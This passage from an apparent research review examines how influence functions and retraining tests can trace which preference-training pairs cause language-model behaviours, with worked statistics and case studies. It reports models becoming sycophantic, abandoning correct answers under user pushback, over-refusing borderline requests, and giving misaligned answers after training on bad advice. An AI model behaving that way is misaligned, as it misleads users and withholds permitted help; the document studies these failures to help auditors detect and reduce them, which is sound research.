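AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen swapped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unswapped one. Average precision measures how concentrated the swapped pairs are at the top of the ranking. Influence functions were clearly the best of the five on both measures. They found more swapped pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro at the same rate of false alarms, but those models were told only to judge which response was more helpful and honest, and their instructions didn't name the bias.

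Despite these figures, most of the pairs a reviewer would have to read were not swapped. Catching 80% of the swapped sycophancy labels meant also flagging 51% of the unswapped pairs. Among 15,000 pairs, that is about 7,800 flagged to find 500. For length, it is about 5,500 flagged to find 790. The top of the ranking is more useful. In the original dataset, with no planted errors, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the highest length-bias scores to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

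The method can also compare annotators. In a simulation, an expert labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert labelled 8,218, each giving different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Min and colleagues used influence on the expert's pairs to divide the non-expert's labels into better and worse halves, then inferred new weights from the difference. Agreement between the two annotators started at about 73% and rose by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both perceived every quality identically and disagreed only about its importance, which is unlikely for real annotator pools.

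### The validation set defines harm

Min and colleagues repeated the length test on the same pairs, but changed the definition of a good answer by using the *Verbose* set, the 3,492 validation pairs in which annotators had chosen the longer response. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly as far below chance as the original result was above it. The scores still separated the swapped pairs from the rest just as well, but the biased labels now scored as helpful and many correct ones as harmful.

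An influence score therefore can't reveal a bias that the validation set shares. Swapping labels based on these scores can also overcorrect the reward model. When the researchers swapped the labels of the most suspicious 9.84% of the length data and retrained the model, its accuracy on the *Concise* set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a model trained on data without planted errors. Its accuracy on the *Verbose* set fell from 44.9% to 38.1%.

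Response length explains both changes. The model trained on clean data picked the shorter response in about 58% of pairs, whether or not annotators had preferred it, and its accuracy across all validation pairs was only 49%. Swapping labels raised the share of pairs in which it picked the shorter response to between 62% and 64%. The correction mostly changed the model's length preference, with no sign that it improved the model's accuracy at identifying the better response.

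The validation set also has to resemble the training data. The AUC for length bias was 0.620 when the validation set was 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2. Size mattered less, since around 50 pairs were enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy.

An auditor needs a separate validation set for refusals, sycophancy and harmful compliance. The over-refusal set could contain harmless requests with a helpful answer as chosen and a refusal as rejected, while the harmful compliance set would contain dangerous requests with the refusal as chosen. A training pair can easily score as harmful on one of these sets and helpful on the other. Adding the two scores would hide the conflict, as averaging the safety tests did for OLMo 3.

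### What the scores estimate in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition, because developers stop training before it converges and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that it also moves the result away from the effect of leaving an example out.

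*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) follows Bae and others (2022) in a more modest interpretation, that influence functions in a neural network approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how a trained model changes when one example gets more weight while the model has to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. It describes a small adjustment to the finished model, whereas the definition of an influential source depends on retraining from the SFT checkpoint without that source. The two effects can differ when other pairs would have taught the model the same thing.

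The effect of leaving out one example is a poor standard anyway, because randomness in training drowns it out. Researchers therefore often test predictions for large groups. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 GPT-2 models, each retrained on a different half of the data. For each half $S_r$, it adds up the scores of the examples included and compares the sums with the measured losses $Y_r$:

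$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_r}\text{score}(i),\; Y_r\Big)$$

The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the pair scores rank all the retrained models correctly and about 0 if they contain no information. It tests whether the sum of the pair scores in a group predicts the group's effect, which an auditor needs to know before summing scores over a source.

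### Do high-scoring examples matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the best-known criticism of influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and benign examples, then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on a harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92% of the time. With 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, depending on the approximation. Picking at random would give 8%. Ranking by the similarity of internal representations was right in 97.7% of cases.

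That comparison covers one example per query. When Li and colleagues counted how many of the harmful examples ranked near the top, representation similarity found 51% on Llama 2 but only 16% on Mistral, where influence functions found about 11%. They attribute the weak results of influence functions to errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not change what a model does.

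However, the test relies on the harmful examples being the influential ones. It mostly measures whether a method recognises a category, which a good classifier does better. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested the effect of removal directly. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition. Cosine similarity between gradients, which doesn't use a Hessian, worked almost as well.

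A second test used equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Some bad examples evidently do more damage than others, so identifying them all doesn't show which have the largest effects.

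Other retraining tests have had weaker results. When Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small language model less toxic, removing the most influential tenth of its training text reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's fluency. The scores improved when they subtracted the influence on harmless text from the influence on toxic text, which cancels out the influence of common words and punctuation. The gradient of a preference pair already contains a similar contrast, between two responses to the same prompt.

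Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an adapter on 25,000 examples from OLMo 3's supervised training data and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusal. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% according to EK-FAC, activations, probes or a language model acting as judge. Except for refusal, this rarely reduced a behaviour more than random removal did. The methods were not simply broken, since most of them worked well on a mixture with a known answer, 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed half the data:

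| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the most computationally intensive of these methods, was barely better than chance here. When the bad data form an obvious category, reading them takes fewer resources and is more reliable. The activation method removed slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment far more, which also suggests that bad examples differ in their effects.

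Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already present in the model before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours but did not increase refusals. If they are right, attribution found no responsible examples because no small group was responsible. The same can happen in a preference audit, in which case the correct finding is that no source dominates.

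High-scoring examples can also matter without showing the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three kinds of influence score ranked these sentences highly. On average the top examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss ordinary-looking pairs at the top of a sycophancy ranking without a retraining test.

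The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen and Llama models and found that one model's scores were useful for filtering another model's data, but less useful than the second model's own scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the same preference pair can help one model and harm another. Scoring with a small substitute model saves computing time, but an auditor should check the scores against at least one retraining run of the model under audit.

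## When do pair scores add up to the influence of a whole source?

Once an auditor has scored every pair, adding up the scores within each source takes seconds, while leave-one-source-out takes dozens of training runs. The sum is the influence function's prediction of the effect of removing the whole source. It is usually too small because of the hat value, a quantity that meta-analysts already compute.

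### From influence to deletion

Deleting the sixth of the six invented trials lowered the mean by 2.2 points, but the influence function predicted a fall of 1.83. The influence function uses the curvature of all six trials, so it divides the trial's 11-point distance from the mean by six. Deletion also removes the trial's own share of the curvature, so the correct divisor is five.

The same thing happens in any linear regression. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, start from a formula that statisticians have known since the 1970s:

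$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

Each row of the matrix $X$ holds the predictors $x_i$ for one data point, and $e_i$ is that point's residual. The numerator, with its minus sign, is the influence function's prediction. $h_i$ is the leverage, also called the hat value. Each of the six trials has a leverage of 1/6, so the denominator is 5/6, and 1.83 divided by 5/6 is 2.2.

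Dividing by $1-h_i$ also converts the sixth trial's distance from the full mean, 11 points, into its distance from the mean of the other five, 13.2 points, which is the numerator of its deleted residual. So with fixed weights, the deletion diagnostics of meta-analysis are the same calculation as the influence function, plus a correction for leverage.

### Leverage of a group

For a group of points $S$, a matrix takes the place of the single leverage:

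$$\hat\theta_{-S} - \hat\theta = -(X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top (I - M_S)^{-1} e_S, \qquad M_S = X_S (X^\top X)^{-1} X_S^\top$$

The diagonal of $M_S$ holds the leverage of each point in the group. The other entries, called cross-leverages, measure how strongly two points affect each other's fitted values. Replacing $(I - M_S)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix gives the plain sum of influence scores. Setting only the cross-leverages to zero gives the sum of the exact effects of deleting each point alone.

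The seven-trial example, with two extreme trials, shows the difference. Together the two have a leverage of 2/7.

| Estimated fall in the mean without both trials | Points |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two influence scores | 2.69 |
| Sum of the two single deletions | 3.14 |
| True fall | 3.77 |

In general, if a group has leverage $h$ in the direction that matters, its summed scores capture a fraction $1-h$ of the effect. They capture half of the effect at a leverage of 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9. The delta-learning part supplies 48% of the OLMo 3 pairs, so its leverage would be about 0.5 if its pairs constrained the model as much as the others do.

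A small source can have high leverage too. Suppose safety prompts make up 3% of a mixture but almost no other pairs involve refusals. Nearly all the curvature in the direction that governs refusals then comes from this source, so summed scores would badly understate its effect. This is a problem for an auditor, because the audit is meant to find small sources that determine a behaviour on their own.

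Near-duplicates have the same problem. Hu and colleagues show that removing all $c$ copies of a point has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one copy, where $h$ is the leverage of each copy. With ten copies that each have a leverage of 0.09, the ratio is 91, whereas adding up the individual effects would give 10. A preference source written from a template could behave like this, with each pair looking unimportant because nine others are nearly identical to it.

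### How well sums predicted real removals

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sums on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 subsets containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained a logistic regression without each one. They chose many of the subsets to contain points that should act together, such as points with similar features or gradients, or points with large influence on the same test example.

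Rank correlations between the predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. An auditor could therefore have trusted the predicted order of the groups but not the predicted size of their effects.

Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups by summing the influence of the examples each crowdworker had written in a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. This is close to auditing annotator pools. The rank correlation between these sums and the effects measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others.

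The other natural groups came from labelling rules for texts about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence tracked how many examples it labelled, not how accurate it was. Each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a large group shifted the balance between the classes. A preference source in which every chosen response is a refusal might have a large influence for the same reason, however good its labels are.

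No theorem guarantees such high correlations. Koh and colleagues constructed data in which the summed scores had the wrong sign for some groups. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) suggest why summed scores work better on real data. If most points have similar leverage, the scores are all too small by a similar factor, so their order is preserved. In one of their tests, on pictures of cats and dogs, leverage varied with how they selected the subsets, and the scores were wrong in order as well as size.

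The linear datamodeling score might not reveal such a failure. Hu and colleagues object that it assumes additive effects and so may favor methods that make the same assumption. It is also limited for source audits because it tests predictions on models trained on random halves of the data, which still contain about half of every source. A method can predict those models well without being tested on the removal of an entire source.

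### Corrections

Rubinstein and Hopkins divide each point's score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the point's leverage, before summing. This adds almost no computing time in logistic regression, and on five datasets it brought most predictions close to the results of retraining with up to 5% of the data removed. The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. In ordinary regression the leverages sum to the number of coefficients, so 2,048 coefficients and 9,600 points give an average leverage of 0.21. A language model has far more weights than any preference dataset has pairs, and only regularisation or a short training run can keep leverage down.

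But summing the corrected scores still only adds up the effects of single deletions, so in the seven-trial example the total would be 3.14 rather than 3.77. The accuracy guarantee that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove requires the gradients of different points to be nearly unrelated, which is not true of a source whose pairs all push the model the same way.

Second-order group influence includes some of the interactions. The matrix in the group formula can be written as a series,

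$$(I - M_S)^{-1} = I + M_S + M_S^2 + \dots$$

and keeping the first two terms instead of one raises the estimate for the two extreme trials from 2.69 to 3.46. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a version for other models. Their extra term grows with the square of the group's share of the data, which is why it hardly matters for single points. When they removed half of the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, it improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. In deep neural networks, however, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate was good.

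One can also keep the whole series by taking a Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the group:

$$\text{influence: } H^{-1} g_S \qquad\qquad \text{Newton step: } (H - H_S)^{-1} g_S$$

Here $g_S$ and $H_S$ are the group's summed gradient and Hessian, and $H$ is the summed Hessian of all the data. The formula was very accurate on most datasets in Koh and colleagues' experiments. It requires a new matrix inverse for every group, which is infeasible for all possible subsets but more feasible for 23 prompt datasets. Basu and colleagues' findings in deep networks make it doubtful that the formula would work on a language model.

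### Masking as shared leverage

A model with a single parameter is enough to show how two preference sources hide each other. Let $\theta$ be the model's margin for refusing a certain kind of request, with 0 as its value at the SFT checkpoint. Two sources have 100 pairs each, and every pair teaches the same refusal. A penalty holds the model near the checkpoint:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -200\log\sigma(\theta) + \tfrac12\theta^2$$

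Training on both sources gives a margin of 3.91. Without one of them it is 3.36, and without either it is 0.

| Estimated fall in the margin without both sources | |
|---|---|
| Sum of the influence scores | 0.81 |
| Sum of the two single removals | 1.11 |
| Newton step | 3.91 |
| True fall | 3.91 |

The two sources share a leverage of 0.79, so the influence scores capture about a fifth of their effect. Retraining without each source in turn captures little more. The Newton step is exact here only because removing both sources leaves nothing but the quadratic penalty. To use it, the auditor would also have to suspect the two sources together, a problem that random subsets of sources are meant to solve.

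*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports equally stark cases in ordinary regression. In the first, adding one very distant point to 1,000 points with a downward slope tilted the fitted line upwards. The line passed so close to this outlier that its residual, and therefore its influence score, was almost zero. The BCG trial's unusual latitude and year hid its effect on the coefficients in the same way. Correcting for leverage solves the single-outlier case but not the second, in which a clump of ten distant points, 1% of the data, changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Summed scores, with or without this correction, picked a mixture of clump points and ordinary points, and removing those did not restore the downward slope.

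Removing one point at a time and refitting each time found exactly the ten points. Once the first few are gone, they no longer mask the influence of the rest, whose scores rise. Hu and colleagues got better results with this greedy method than with one-pass scores on regression, classification and a small neural network. It can still fail at the first step if the most influential single point is not in the most influential group. For a language model, each step would also require another training run.

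### Behaviours with a threshold

Some interactions come from how a behaviour is measured. Suppose a model refuses a request if its training data contains at least 51 of 101 related refusals. With all 101 present, removing any one changes nothing, so each has an individual influence of zero, but if 51 are removed together, the model stops refusing the request.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out the general rule. They treat a behaviour $f$ as a function of which examples are in the training set, where each example is included with probability $p$. The average effect of deleting a group $I$ is then

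$$\mathrm{Inf}_I(f) = p\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) \;-\! \sum_{\substack{J\subseteq I\\ |J|\ge 2}} (-1)^{|J|}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|J|/2}\hat f_J$$

$\mathrm{Inf}_i$ is the average difference that including example $i$ makes, and $\hat f_J$ measures the interaction among the examples in $J$. The scores add up to the group's effect if the interactions are zero or cancel. Otherwise the group's effect can differ greatly from the sum. For a threshold like the one above, Saunshi and colleagues prove that the effect can exceed the sum by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

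Real behaviours usually have softer thresholds. If the probability of refusing is a logistic function of the share of related examples present, the log-odds of refusing are linear in that share, and the pairs' influences on the log-odds add up exactly. This is a reason to score pairs by their effect on the log-odds, even if the auditor reports the refusal rate.

Changing the scale does not remove masking, though. In the invented mixture where sources B and E both cause over-refusal, removing each source on its own lowers the log-odds by amounts that add up to 0.08, while removing both together lowers them by 1.02, because the two sources are redundant with each other.

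Saunshi and colleagues also estimated the interactions for 1,000 test examples in trained networks. The interactions were small for almost half of the examples and largest near the model's decision boundary, where it was unsure of the answer. This is partly because the measure compares the interactions with the size of the margin, which is small near the boundary. But tests of over-refusal consist of borderline requests, so an auditor should not expect sums of pair scores to work best on them.

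### The smallest set that overturns a conclusion

So far the group has been given, but one can also look for the small group whose removal would change a conclusion most. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) defines the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change that dropping at most a given share of the data can produce. Testing every possible group is infeasible. With 400 data points, there are more than a billion ways to drop four, and testing them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

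Their approximation uses influence scores:

1. Compute the influence of every point on the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two averages.
2. Sort the points and take those that push hardest in the direction of the current conclusion, up to the permitted share.
3. Add up their scores to predict the change.
4. Remove them and repeat the analysis.

If the conclusion changes in the last step, it certainly depends on those points, however rough the scores were. Finding no change is much less conclusive, because masking may have hidden a set of points that would have changed the conclusion.

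Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known studies in economics. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. This robustness depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of individual results, and a larger sample does not increase it. For example, if 10,000 normally distributed measurements have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean is five standard errors above zero, yet dropping the highest 3% makes it negative. With a million measurements, the mean is 50 standard errors above zero, and dropping the highest 3% still makes it negative.

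*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* applies the method to the votes behind rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, the ranking comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, with one score per language model. Each vote then has an influence of

$$H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - \hat p_n)$$

on the scores. The vector $x_n$ has a 1 for one model and a −1 for the other, $y_n$ records whether the former won, and $\hat p_n$ is its predicted chance of winning. Surprising votes count most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times the influence of a win.

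| Votes | Judge | Dropped to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Dropping two votes from Chatbot Arena swaps the two versions of GPT-4 in first and second place. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model's answer. Refitting confirmed a change in ranking in all nine datasets the study tested, which also included basketball and tennis results. Dropping a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, about 575, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials.

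MT-bench has 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students, which may explain why its ranking is more robust. The gap between the leading models also matters. Removing every Chatbot Arena vote that involved the second-placed model raised the number of votes needed to change the leader from two to 38.

### From a ranking to a trained model

The same search can be used on preference data. An auditor can use pair scores to pick a small set of pairs, remove it and retrain. A clear change in behaviour is then evidence that the set influenced it, even if the scores were inaccurate. Surprising labels also get more weight here, because the factor $\sigma(-u)$ in the gradient of a preference pair is the same quantity as the surprise in a vote.

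Confirmation is harder for a language model than for a Bradley-Terry ranking. A laptop can find the ranking's unique best fit in moments, but a language model doesn't have one, so each check needs the same repeated runs and random controls as leave-one-source-out.

The extreme fragility probably does not carry over to most behaviours. A ranking flips as soon as two scores cross, and on Chatbot Arena the scores were almost equal. A sycophancy rate is an average over many prompts and has no point at which it flips, so two ordinary pairs out of 259,922 would hardly change it. But if a source only just passes the auditor's threshold for dominance, a few pairs may decide whether it gets that label.

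A small set of pairs that changes the behaviour doesn't have to come from one source. The pairs are chosen to have the largest effect, and they may be mislabelled pairs scattered across the mixture. If most of them do come from one source, that source is a good candidate for leave-one-source-out retraining.

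## Which preference sources make models sycophantic?

Work from 2026 shows that human-labelled datasets differ widely in how much they favour agreement, and that one of the largest measured increases in sycophancy came from pairs that no human had labelled. For several years, the usual explanation had been human annotators. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) recounts. OpenAI suspected that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, which fits the same explanation.

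### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a preference for agreement in the labels makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. When a developer trains a model $\pi_0$ to earn a high reward $r$ without drifting too far, the ideal result is

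$$\pi_\eta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\eta$ is the strength of the optimisation. (It works in the opposite direction to the $\beta$ of DPO, where a larger value means less drift.) If $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing with the false belief, training changes it by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

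where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\eta r}$ among agreeing and correcting responses. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, every correcting response has a reward of 0, and $\eta$ is 1. A model that agrees 20% of the time will then agree 40% of the time, while one that starts at 1% will only reach 2.7%. The same reward can therefore make one model much more sycophantic and leave another nearly unchanged.

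The reward itself comes from preference pairs. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects, directly compare the two kinds of response. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward for agreement exceeds that for correction exactly when the average log-odds over mixed pairs is positive:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right] > 0$$

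with $y_1$ the agreeing response and $y_0$ the correcting one. Counting wins isn't enough. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions where a user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the correct one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made the output more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of responses to choose from. The same procedure made the output less sycophantic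 on the other prompts. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but it correctly predicted the direction of change here.

### Three human datasets

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three public datasets. Chatbot Arena contains users' votes, HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful response, and Community Alignment contains choices that annotators in five countries made among four responses. A language model rated how each response treated the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments on 92% of items in one check and 93% in another.

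| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

When the two responses differed in agreeableness, annotators chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore differ because the two datasets have different numbers of ties.

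Each dataset can be treated as a study in a meta-analysis, with the gap as its effect. The heterogeneity figures that follow are a calculation made here from the published shares, not a result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of comparisons in which the chosen response was more and less agreeable, the gap has a sampling variance of

$$v = \frac{p_+ + p_- - (p_+ - p_-)^2}{n}$$

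For Community Alignment, $n$ is the number of four-way choices (10,964), because the three pairs from each choice are not independent. The standard errors are then 0.5 to 0.6 points. $Q$ is 154, compared with 2 expected by chance, $I^2$ is 99%, and the between-dataset standard deviation is about 5 points. The average gap is 6.9 points, but with only three datasets its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 19. Community Alignment's deleted residual is −4.7, which is outside the usual limit of ±1.96 but within ±12.7, the limit for three sources. The datasets clearly differ, but three are too few to establish that Community Alignment is anomalous.

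These gaps also include agreement with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a fault, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these slices may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give standard errors of 5 points or more. The negative sign in Community Alignment is therefore uncertain, but its 26-point difference from Chatbot Arena is harder to attribute to chance.

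Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may hold the mistaken belief it contains. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions, so its large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. However, the three datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that generated the responses.

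Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these datasets, so the gaps describe the labels, not their effect on a model's behaviour. They did train models to test another source of preferences, the rubric an AI judge follows. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, a language model wrote one rubric emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. The request for rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated users' views and penalised answers that challenged those views. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of cases with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge.

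The difference had the same sign for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 random values, the sign varied. Changing the rubric can therefore shift sycophancy even when the prompts stay the same, though the shift here was only about 3 points.

### A source without sycophantic pairs

Blank and colleagues measured a much larger increase in OLMo 3 during DPO, from 12.5% to 31.6%. The rate of abandoned answers rose for ten of the eleven challenges and stayed at zero for the other. The average was 33.0% after the final training stage, which uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

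Training on the delta-learning part alone gave a rate of 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%), compared with 21.1% for the equally large GPT-judged part. Each result comes from a single training run, but even with the 4-point standard deviation that Fraser and colleagues found in their worst case, chance would rarely produce a 17-point difference.

Removing the delta-learning part and the small multi-turn part from the full mixture lowers the rate by 10.5 points. Removing a random half of the mixture would probably lower the rate somewhat too, but Blank and colleagues did not test this. The comparison between the two equal parts is therefore better evidence that delta learning is a dominant source.

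Another experiment shows that the prompts aren't the cause. The sycophancy rate of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same institute, fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during its own DPO stage. Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but replaced the chosen and rejected responses with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the two models behind OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs. With these responses, the rate rose to 27.0%.

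Reading the OLMo 3 pairs does not reveal this. Only 11 of them include a user correcting a fact, and none shows a model giving in to a wrong correction. A language model also scored every pair for agreement with the user's views. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true beliefs. Pooled over the false beliefs, the log-odds that the agreeing response was chosen are −2.1, so by Shapira and colleagues' measure the data should have made OLMo 3 less sycophantic. An auditor who checked these labels the way Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the human datasets would probably have approved them.

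### What the student picks up from its teachers

DPO can change a behaviour that no pair displays because it learns from the difference between the two generating models, or teachers. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best predicts the labels is $\ln\big(p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)\big)$. Setting this equal to DPO's own reward gives the ideal student:

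$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student does more of whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, so it can end up more extreme than either teacher. For example, the student trained on the delta-learning pairs abandoned correct answers almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of its two teachers. Strictly, the formula applies only to prompts like those in the training data. Users in that data almost never challenge an answer, so the effect on challenged answers depends on how the model generalises.

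Imitating good responses has a weaker effect than contrasting them with bad ones. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's chosen responses alone, the rate rose to 21.3%. Six other contrastive methods gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, though some of the resulting models often failed to give a readable answer.

Blank and colleagues then trained students on 15 new combinations of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, predicted the student's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76. These six combinations include the original one:

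| Chosen teacher (rate) | Rejected teacher (rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

Reversing the labels of the original pairs gave the clearest result, lowering the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%. The reversal is useful as a test but not as a remedy. The reversed model's accuracy on the exam the questions came from fell from 56.3% at the SFT checkpoint to 39.3%, partly because its long answers ran past the length limit. It also still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option.

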